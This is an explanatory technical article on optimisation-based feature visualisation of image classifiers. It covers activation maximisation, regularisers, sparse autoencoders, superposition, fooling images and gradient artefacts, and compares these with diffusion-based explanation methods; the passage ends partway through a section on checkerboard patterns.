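# Optimisation-based feature visualisation as a baseline for diffusion-based explanations of vision models

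## What is an optimised image meant to explain?

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The classic version starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels until one chosen part of the network responds strongly. This search is called activation maximisation, and its result is an *optimised image*. People take this image to show what activates the chosen part. More recently, researchers have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to make more natural-looking pictures for the same purpose. They compare their results with the older optimised images.

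### From pixels to activations

A digital image enters a vision network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists of *neurons*. A neuron multiplies some numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and, in a very common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

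Researchers have worked out some of what vision models learn to detect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, and took their examples from InceptionV1, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Early layers contain neurons for edges and curves. Later layers combine these into larger things, such as a dog head made of eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues present the general version of this account as speculative, and acknowledge that many researchers are deeply sceptical of it.

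An explanation can target anything in the network whose response to an image can be expressed as a single number. We call any such thing a *unit* and write $s(x)$ for its activation on image $x$.

A neuron in InceptionV1 receives input from one patch of the image. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron that responds to snouts has a copy at each position, and these copies together form a *channel*. Maximising one neuron produces a snout in one place, while maximising the whole channel tends to fill the picture with snouts. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an influential account of the method, maximises channels for most of its images.

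A *class output* sits at the far end of the network, one for each category it can assign, such as "Labrador". It comes in two forms: a raw score, or logit, and the probability that a final step called the softmax computes from all the scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the logits. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "Labrador" is often to push down every other class, which tells a viewer little about Labradors. (Usage varies here. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, a diffusion-based method, call internal units and class outputs alike "neurons".)

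### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there is none, because the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. Another neuron in this network responds to several kinds of ball, which is a milder case because the balls look different but belong to one idea.

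The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the idea that the network stores more features than it has neurons. A *feature* here is a direction in a layer's activity (a particular mix of neurons) meant to stand for one concept.

A made-up example with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Suppose that negative activations are allowed and that the features have directions 120 degrees apart: (0.87, 0.5) for snouts, (−0.87, 0.5) for car fronts and (0, −1) for leaves. The second neuron has the value 0.5 for a snout alone and for a car front alone, so it is polysemantic. A later layer can still recover the snout by projecting the activity onto the snout direction. The projection is 1 for a snout alone and −0.5 for a car front or a leaf alone, and setting negative values to zero removes the false readings. If a snout and a car front appear in the same image, the snout reading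 falls to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most images and they rarely appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks trained on artificial data. A network with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important features when all five were usually present, and began to represent more as the features became sparse. A large layer has room for far more features, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of the toy networks' behaviour carries over to real networks. Olah and colleagues found suggestive evidence in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car neuron but the next spreads the car feature across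 neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the features may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Each neuron then mixes several features even though the features do not interfere with one another. With or without superposition, the single neuron may be the wrong unit to explain, and it is better to look for directions.

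A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity $v$ as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. In its simplest form it computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a + b,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises $\|v-\hat v\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate copy of $v$. The second charges for every active entry of $a$, so most entries end up at zero on any given image. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one SAE feature. It is a single number that depends on the image, so one can optimise an image for an SAE feature exactly as for a neuron.

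The features do tend to look cleaner. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and scored each unit by how similar its activating images are to one another. In every layer tested, the best raw neuron scored 0.01. With one common type of SAE, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. These scores are for the best unit in each layer, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. The score also tracks human judgement reasonably well. When 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time.

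A more basic worry is that SAE features are estimates, and nobody has a list of the network's true features to check them against. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A tidy SAE feature is therefore a better candidate for explanation than a messy neuron, but it may not be part of how the network works. Researchers have largely accepted this uncertainty in recent work. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, explains features of the vision model DINOv3 found with a *transcoder*, an SAE variant that imitates the computation of part of a network instead of copying its activity.

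### Three pictures of one unit

A unit in a vision model might respond to dog snouts: a dark nose, two nostrils, and short fur around them. How could someone who didn't already know this find it out?

The oldest approach is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest $s(x)$, called the unit's *dataset examples*. For the snout unit, these would be close-ups of dogs. They are real images of the kind the network has to process, and images further down the ranking show what activates the unit moderately. But a snout in a photograph is attached to a face, usually with eyes and ears, and often appears with a collar or a lawn. A viewer would reasonably guess that the unit responds to dog faces, and couldn't tell from the photographs which part of the face matters. The collection may also lack an image that would settle the question.

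An optimised image of the same unit would probably show overlapping, oddly coloured noses, perhaps a dozen, without the rest of the dog. Olah and colleagues argue that such an image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the unit respond more. This is nearly right, but in practice the optimisation also needs a *regulariser*, a penalty or restriction that steers it away from noise. As Zhou and colleagues object, the result then mixes what the unit responds to with what the regulariser favours. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels produces smooth images for any unit.

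A trained generator would instead produce a convincing photograph of a dog with its muzzle towards the camera, and a different dog with each new sample. The picture looks right because the generator supplies an *image prior*, an assumption about which images are likely, which it has learned from data. But this brings back a difficulty of the dataset examples, because the generator has also learned from photographs which things tend to appear together, such as noses with dogs and dogs with lawns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned in 2017, about earlier generators, that it may be unclear which parts of such an image come from the model under study and which from the prior.

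They placed all the approaches on one scale, from optimisation with no regulariser at one end to dataset examples at the other, with learned priors close to the dataset end. Images become more realistic toward the dataset end, at the risk of misleading correlations.

Comparing more than one kind of image helps to identify what a unit responds to. The optimised image for unit 143 in InceptionV1's mixed4a layer had eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several optimised images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised their guess to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

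### Why diffusion papers choose this baseline

A *baseline* is an existing method that researchers test on the same task and with the same measurements as a new method, to show what the new one adds. For example, a realism score of 0.7 for the new method means little without the baseline's score.

Activation maximisation suits this role because its goal is the same. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, set the two side by side. In the notation used here, the older method looks for

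$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \,[\,s(x) - R(x)\,],$$

where $R$ is the regulariser, and theirs looks for

$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \, s(G(t)),$$

where $G$ is a text-to-image generator and $t$ is the numerical form of its prompt. The term $R$ has gone, since the generator now does its job. The comparison comes close to testing a single change, from a hand-written image prior to a learned one. It isn't perfectly clean, because the search has also moved from pixels to prompts, and Zhou and colleagues argue that many SAE features are too fine-grained or too hard to put into words for any prompt to reach.

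Attribution methods, which are also popular, explain a single prediction by highlighting the regions of the photograph that mattered for it. They do not show what a unit responds to in general.

The baseline also needs little besides the network, with no captions, labels or vocabulary of concepts to choose from. This matters most for SAE features, which are numbered entries in a dictionary with no correct name attached. Carnemolla and colleagues describe their own method as "data-free" because it uses neither the classifier's training data nor any labels. This is true, but the method relies on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures, whereas optimising an image requires no such model.

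"Activation maximisation" covers many recipes of very different quality, however, and a weak one flatters whatever stands next to it.

### Realism and faithfulness

A picture of the snout unit can be judged by its *realism*, which is how closely it resembles natural images, and its *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what drives the unit.

Zhou and colleagues express the tension between them in terms of distributions. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and $q$ the distribution of the images a method produces. They want the average activation under $q$ to reach a chosen level $m$, and among all such $q$ they want the one closest to $p$:

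$$\min_q \ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \ge m,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. They call the activation requirement "faithfulness" and the closeness to $p$ "interpretability". Both are stand-ins that one can compute. The authors themselves grant that interpretability is not the same as realism, and that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural. Activation has its own limits as a stand-in for faithfulness. A picture that barely activates a unit can hardly show what drives it, so high activation is necessary, but it is not enough.

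Suppose good photographs of snouts give the unit an activation of about 10. A generator produces a realistic image of a Labrador with an activation of 3. This image is misleading, because a viewer would conclude that the unit detects Labradors. An optimised image of floating noses on a grey background reaches 14. It doesn't look like a photograph, but it would lead the viewer to conclude correctly that the unit detects noses. Without the regulariser, the optimisation may reach 30 with a fine, static-like pattern in which nobody can see a snout. Activation alone would rank this image first of the three, but a viewer would learn nothing from it about how the unit behaves on photographs of dogs.

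An image can also fail to explain a polysemantic unit. If the snout unit also responds to car fronts, a lifelike image of a dog with an activation of 10 passes both tests but shows only half of what the unit responds to.

The static-like pattern may not be a glitch. According to an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, nobody has conclusively shown that such patterns are absent from natural images, or that networks make no use of them there. Researchers remove them because people can't read them, and over the years they have kept whichever changes to their methods made the pictures clearer to people. A clear picture of a snout is therefore weak evidence that the unit is simple, because it may show only the part of what the unit does that people can most easily understand.

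## How is an image optimised to activate a unit?

Optimisation makes hundreds or thousands of small changes to a grid of pixels, each of which raises the unit's activation slightly. Most methods also penalise images that look like noise. The methods differ mainly in this penalty and in how they make the changes.

### The objective and the update rule

The objective given earlier gains a weight $\lambda$ on the regulariser:

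$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \,[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,].$$

Researchers choose $\lambda$ by hand. $R$ has no effect on the image when $\lambda = 0$, but a very large $\lambda$ makes $R$ outweigh the unit's activation, so every unit gets nearly the same picture, such as a flat grey square if $R$ penalises contrast.

No formula yields the maximum directly, because $s(x)$ comes out of many layers of arithmetic. But it is possible to work out how much $s$ would change if any one number in the image changed slightly. Suppose that raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 raises the snout unit's activation by 0.002. The slope for that value is then 0.2. The list of slopes for all the values is the *gradient*. One backward pass through the network computes all of them together, about 155,000 for a colour image 227 pixels wide and high. The image then moves a short way along the gradient of the whole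 objective:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[\,s(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\,\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is *gradient ascent*. Training a network uses the same machinery the other way round: there the images stay fixed and the weights change, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

A run for the snout unit might start from an image of random noise, on which the unit's activation is close to zero. The first gradient also looks like noise, with a slight tendency to darken some places and lighten others. The program adds $\eta$ times this gradient to the image, runs the new image through the network and recomputes the gradient, which depends on the image. After a few dozen steps, dark blotches appear. Once a blotch vaguely resembles a nose, adding nostrils raises the activation, which it would not have done in plain noise, so the nose fills in quickly. Then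 the activation levels off. The program stops after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a chosen threshold.

The search fails at the start if the unit ends in a ReLU and outputs exactly zero on the noise, because every slope is then zero and gradient ascent cannot change the image. Maximising the total before the ReLU avoids this. Gradient ascent also finds only a *local* maximum, an image that no small change improves, and a very different image might activate the unit more strongly.

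The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an optimisation run without a regulariser for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise.

### Choosing the target

If the target is a single neuron, only the pixels in the patch that feeds it have a non-zero gradient, so the rest of the image stays the same unless the regulariser changes it. For a channel, $s(x)$ is the sum or average over all positions, and each position contributes to the gradient in its own patch.

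We can also maximise the response of a whole layer, measured as the sum of its squared activations. The slope of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the slope of $a$, so the units that already respond most are weighted most heavily, and the optimisation exaggerates patterns that were faintly present in the image. DeepDream pictures are made with this objective.

Class outputs need more care. Write $s_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$ for its probability after the softmax. The gradient of the probability is

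$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla s_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla s_k\Big).$$

If the image gets a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" and almost nothing for "Labrador", the push away from wolves inside the brackets has a weight of 0.9, nearly as much as the push towards Labradors. This is the usual reason for preferring logits. A second difficulty is that the gradient is tiny when 1,000 classes start out about equally likely, because the factor $p_c$ in front of the brackets is then about 0.001.

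*Feature Visualization* mentions this alternative, that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. Taking the logarithm of $p_c$ removes the small factor from the gradient, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found the results no better than with raw probabilities. This is some evidence that tiny gradients are not the whole explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless make a case for maximising the softmax probability. Maximising the logit for "hartebeest" tends to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", because the two antelopes look alike, and the impala logit may even be higher. Such an image does not show what is particular to the hartebeest output. Maximising the probability forces the image to separate the two classes. The choice between logit and probability therefore depends on whether the image should show what raises a class's score or what distinguishes that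 class from others.

### Limiting contrast

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation under that name. They used no penalty and fixed the overall size of the image instead:

$$\hat x = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} s(x),$$

where $\|x\|$, the *norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Before its ReLU, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum $s(x) = w\cdot x$ (plus a constant). Its gradient is $w$ for every image, and doubling the contrast doubles the weighted sum, so without a limit the search never ends. Among images with norm $\rho$, the one that maximises $s(x)$ is $\rho w/\|w\|$, which is a picture of the unit's weights. This makes the first layer a useful check on the method, since anyone can look at those weights directly.

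Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural photographs (12 by 12). They set each starting pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset after every step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose. They tried nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. The images for some third-layer units in the digit networks showed shapes resembling digits, and those for some units in the photograph networks showed corners.

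Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was optimised for. These results held only for very small images. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged to one solution, and they doubted that a simple picture could still represent a high-level unit as images grew.

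Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised

$$s_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|_2^2,$$

with the logit of a class as the target. For the linear unit above, the solution is $w/(2\lambda)$, the same picture that Erhan and colleagues' constraint gives, at a different contrast. The regulariser was therefore almost unchanged. The target was new, and it came with a name attached, because training with labels fixes which output stands for which class. Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros instead of noise. Their network worked on images from which they had subtracted the average training image, so zero meant "average", and they added the average back at the end. The resulting pictures mix several aspects of a class in one frame. Yosinski,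 Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, later called them slightly discernible.

A limit on the norm restricts only the total contrast, not how the pixels are arranged, so static and a photograph of equal contrast incur the same penalty.

### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues tackled the arrangement of the pixels. In place of a penalty they used an operation $r$ that slightly cleans up the image after each step:

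$$x \leftarrow r\big(x + \eta\,\nabla_x s(x)\big).$$

The squared-norm penalty nearly fits this pattern. Its gradient is $2\lambda x$, so subtracting $\eta$ times this gradient at each step multiplies every pixel by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$. Yosinski and colleagues call this shrinking *decay*, and its main use is to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. The form with $r$ is more general because $r$ can also be an operation that is not the gradient of any penalty.

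Their second operation was a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and so removes fine detail. Because blurring is slow, they applied a narrow blur only every few steps, relying on several narrow blurs adding up to one wide one.

Decay and blur still leave faint patterns all over the background, because almost every pixel has some slope and so changes in whatever way slightly raises the activation. To show only the main object, Yosinski and colleagues added two kinds of clipping, which set unimportant pixels to zero. One clips the pixels with the smallest colour values, and the other clips those that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly means setting that pixel to zero and running the network again, which takes 51,529 runs for a 227 by 227 pixel image. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated the contribution by multiplying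 each of the pixel's three colour values by its slope, adding the products and taking the absolute value of the sum.

Each operation has at least one setting, and the settings interact. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and picked by eye four that complemented one another. The one they judged best used a decay of 0.0001, a blur of width 1.0 every fourth step and no clipping. Another used a narrower blur and clipped the 90% of pixels that contributed least. They recommend viewing all four together, since some bring out fine detail and others broad shapes.

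They write that one can guess the class from such a set of images in nearly every case. That is a real advance on the earlier pictures, but they chose the settings to make the images recognisable. The result shows that the images are recognisable, but not whether the blur removed something the unit responds to.

### Natural pre-images

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, gave a reason to regularise besides legibility. A *pre-image* is an image that produces a chosen response in the network, and a *natural* pre-image also looks like a natural image. People train and use networks on natural images, so the networks' behaviour on other images is more or less unspecified and, Mahendran and Vedaldi argue, of comparatively little interest. Since nobody could define the set of natural images, they used simple proxies for it.

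They minimise

$$R_\alpha(x) + R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) - \frac{C}{Z}\,s(x),$$

which is the same problem as maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ with $\lambda = Z/C$. The constant $Z$ adjusts for the fact that units have very different ranges. It is the largest activation that the unit reaches on the ImageNet validation photographs, multiplied by the squared width of the patch that feeds the unit. This lets them keep $C = 1$ for every unit they visualise in these networks. It also means that the method needs a set of photographs, if only to measure one number per unit.

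The first regulariser, $R_\alpha$, keeps pixel values within a normal range. It divides each pixel's magnitude by a typical magnitude, raises the result to the sixth power and averages over the image. A pixel of typical magnitude contributes 1 to this average and a pixel of twice that magnitude contributes 64. The penalty is infinite if any pixel exceeds twice the typical magnitude. The sixth-power term is needed because, with the hard limit alone, pixel values tended to cluster at the extremes.

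The second is *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) \propto \sum_{u,v,k}\Big[(x_{v,u+1,k}-x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k}-x_{v,u,k})^2\Big]^{\beta/2},$$

where $v$ and $u$ number the rows and columns and $k$ the colours. The exponent $\beta$ decides how the penalty treats edges. Take a row of pixels that has to rise from 0 to 10. With $\beta = 1$, one jump of 10 costs 10, and ten steps of 1 also cost 10. With $\beta = 2$ the jump costs 100 and the ten steps still cost 10. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes in their images. They settled on 2, which removes the spikes and makes everything blurrier. This is a general weakness of penalties on fine detail: a real edge costs as much as noise with the same differences between pixels.

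The third, *jitter*, randomly shifts the image before each step, an idea from Google's "inceptionism" pictures of 2015. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, neighbouring copies of a unit sit 16 pixels apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the jitter range to a quarter of this spacing, which allows shifts of 0 to 3 pixels in each direction. A run of 300 steps took from a few seconds to a few minutes on an ordinary processor, depending on the depth of the layer.

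They also tested whether regularisation helps people understand the images. Thirteen participants saw pairs of images made with no, weak or strong regularisation and picked the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation was always better than none, and for very deep layers strong regularisation was clearly best. The images were photographs reconstructed from a layer's activity, not images optimised for single units, but the regularisers were the same, so the result probably carries over to single units.

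Others added further rules by hand. Nguyen and colleagues list filters that smooth an image while keeping its edges, and penalties that match the colours of small patches to those in real photographs. To get one whole object instead of scattered pieces, some researchers concentrated the changes near the centre of the image or started from an average of training images. Several groups blurred the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail builds up slowly but can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards it over many steps.

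### The recipe in *Feature Visualization*

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made this last idea the core of their method, which has become a standard baseline. For example, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compare their own method with it, under the name "Fourier", in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ converts an image into a list of coefficients, which give the strength and position of each wave, and its inverse $\mathcal F^{-1}$ converts the list back. The recipe adjusts a list $z$ of this kind instead of the pixels. In Fel and colleagues' notation the image is

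$$x = \mathcal F^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $w$ holds one fixed scaling factor per frequency, larger for low frequencies, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The scaling makes a large difference to where the image goes, as a case with only two waves shows. Let $a$ be the strength of a low-frequency wave in the image and $b$ that of a high-frequency one, and take a linear unit

$$s = 3a + 4b.$$

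Plain gradient ascent changes $(a, b)$ in the ratio 3 to 4, so the fine pattern grows faster than the broad one. Suppose we rescale the components by writing $a = u$ and $b = v/4$, then apply gradient ascent to $u$ and $v$. The activation becomes $s = 3u + v$, with slopes 3 and 1, so a step adds $3\eta$ to $u$ and $\eta$ to $v$. This adds $3\eta$ to $a$ but only $0.25\eta$ to $b$, a ratio of 3 to 0.25. The factor 1/4 applies twice, first to the slope and again when $v$ is converted back to $b$.

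Rescaling does not change the objective, since every pair $(a, b)$ is still available and has the same activation. Adding the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2 + b^2)$ gives the objective a maximum at $a = 3$, $b = 4$. Starting from zero with $\eta = 0.1$, plain ascent reaches about (2.6, 3.5) after 20 steps, while the rescaled version reaches about (2.6, 0.5), which is nearly all broad pattern. After 1,000 steps both are within about 0.01 of (3, 4), so rescaling changes the path but affects the result only if the run stops early.

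A real network's objective has many local maxima, so ascent along a different path can end at a different maximum, however long it runs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their parameterisation only speeds up the search or also selects better maxima. Ordinary ascent kept improving slowly as they gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that the benefit is speed. However, their parameterisation still seemed to reduce fine noise when all other regularisers were off.

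The recipe treats colours similarly. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel mostly rise and fall together. The recipe measures this correlation in the training images and describes each colour by three uncorrelated numbers, using a Cholesky decomposition of the correlations for the conversion. Suppose there are only two colours, red and green, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of +1 for both colours then changes each by 1.9 times the step size, while a gradient of +1 for red and −1 for green changes each by only 0.1 times the step size. Brightness therefore changes 19 times faster than hue. As with frequencies, strong colours remain possible but take longer to build up.

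The remaining part of the recipe is a series of random transformations. With the settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used for most of their images, each step goes as follows:

1. Convert the current coefficients into an image and pad it by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
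5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
6. Compute the activation and its gradient, and update the coefficients.

They repeat this 2,560 times at a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size for each coefficient separately. Adam largely evens out differences between slopes, so in the two-wave example it would at first move $u$ and $v$ by about the same amount. The two waves in the image would then change in a ratio of about 1 to 0.25, so the scaling still favours the broad pattern.

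Unlike the change of coordinates, the transformations do alter the objective. The search now maximises the average activation over transformed copies,

$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[\,s(\tau(x))\,\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Imagine a unit whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next. Stripes that match these weights might give it an activation of 10 (before any ReLU), but a shift of one pixel turns this into −10, and over many random shifts the average is about zero. A dark blob 20 pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift. Patterns that depend on exact alignment lose their advantage, and the recipe as listed has no separate penalty $R$.

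The authors thought that the new coordinates produced much better images, and sooner, but cautioned that a really fair comparison is difficult because each method has its own settings to tune. Fel and colleagues report that the recipe needs more and stronger transformations on deeper networks, and that no number of them is enough on modern architectures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the method's limited adoption to this problem and to its reliance on tricks.

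### From early to late layers

Units in early layers receive input from small patches of the image, so their optimised images are small and simple. In AlexNet, the patch is 11 pixels wide for the first convolutional layer, 99 for the third and 163 for the fifth. In VGG-M, a similar network, Mahendran and Vedaldi found coloured edges and blobs in the first layer and much more complex patterns from the third layer on. Yosinski and colleagues show edges and corners in the early layers of their AlexNet-like network, and wheels, eyes, faces and bottles in later layers.

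How tidy this progression looks depends partly on how the examples were chosen. Yosinski and colleagues say they picked theirs by hand to show variety and interpretability, while Mahendran and Vedaldi chose to show the first few units of each layer. Some of Mahendran and Vedaldi's images resemble objects or parts of objects, but most are hard to name, which suggests that several units may have to act together to form a meaning. This fits the later view that single neurons are often the wrong thing to explain.

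Images for units in later layers also vary more between random starts. Mahendran and Vedaldi used four starts for one unit and got what look like four versions of a vehicle wheel. Yosinski and colleagues saw variety increase most between the fifth and sixth layers, where the network switches from applying the same weights at every position to connecting each neuron to the whole previous layer.

Images optimised for class outputs contain recognisable pieces of the object, often several copies of it, in a scrambled arrangement. Mahendran and Vedaldi take this as a sign that the network tolerates hidden parts and large changes in pose, although the optimisation itself may cause some of the scrambling. The images also depend on the network. Those from the much deeper VGG-VD-16 show larger birds and frogs, with distinct feathers and rough skin, than those from AlexNet.

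Some of the most informative images come from intermediate layers. Yosinski and colleagues describe a fifth-layer channel that responds most strongly to dog faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, although none of the nine dataset images that activate it most contain flowers. The optimised images partly reflect this response to flowers.

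## Why do optimised images look unnatural?

Many networks respond strongly to images that resemble nothing in their training data, and maximising $s(x)$ does not keep the search away from them. Passing gradients back through the network also adds fine patterns to the image, and the regularisers that suppress these patterns introduce artefacts of their own. There is also a statistical argument that searching for the single highest-scoring image tends to produce an unusual one.

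### Images that fool a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, set out to produce recognisable images of the classes a network can assign. Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm stored the image with the highest probability so far for each class and made random changes to a copy of one of them. The changed copy then replaced the stored image for any class in which it had a higher probability. One version of the algorithm changed individual pixels, and another changed a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. These formulas tend to produce regular patterns, such as stripes and symmetrical shapes.

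On LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the pixel version took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network classified as a digit with a probability of 99.99%. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median probability over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to natural images. The authors judged that nobody would name the right class from these images without being told it, and called them *fooling images*.

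Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images with gradient ascent. Starting from the average training image plus a little noise, they raised the softmax probability of a class to 99.99% and got mostly unrecognisable pictures. Adding a regulariser made the pictures more recognisable but slightly lowered the probabilities.

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only to tell classes apart. It divides the whole space of possible images into regions, one per class, and the region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside the region gets a high probability of being a starfish even if it is far from every photograph.

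Fooling images still contain some features of their target class. The one for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many repeat one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the class probability slightly. The dozen noses in an optimised image of the snout unit may have the same cause, since each extra nose can add to the activation. If so, the unnatural repetition accurately shows how the unit behaves.

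Some of what makes these images work is specific to one network. About 64% of the regular patterns evolved for one copy of AlexNet got the same top class from a second copy trained from different random starting weights. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), the figure was only 17% to 21%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class. This did not help LeNet, even after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, the median probability assigned to newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class, so it had partly learned to detect this style of picture and had not necessarily learned more about classes such as starfish.

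*Adversarial examples* are closely related to fooling images. They are images, usually photographs, changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a different answer. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues distinguishes the two by where the search begins. A search from noise tends to find a fooling image, while a search from a photograph of a school bus can find a nearly identical picture that the network labels "ostrich".

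A linear unit shows how such a small change can have a large effect. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight is nearly invisible but raises the activation by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the activation by about 0.04. Real networks are nonlinear but can be close to linear over small changes. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that attributes large regions of misplaced confidence to this near-linearity combined with the number of dimensions. A faint pattern spread over the whole image can therefore activate a unit more than a clearly visible snout.

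### Checkerboards in the gradient

Fine patterns dominate an image optimised without a regulariser, and tuning the step size does not remove them. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough run tends to also show some of what the unit detects, but buried in these patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they thought that strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the cause.

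*Strided convolution* and *pooling* both shrink the grid of numbers as it passes through the network. A convolution applies one small filter across the image, and a strided convolution skips positions, for instance by moving the filter two pixels at a time. Pooling replaces each small block of numbers with one number, such as the largest.

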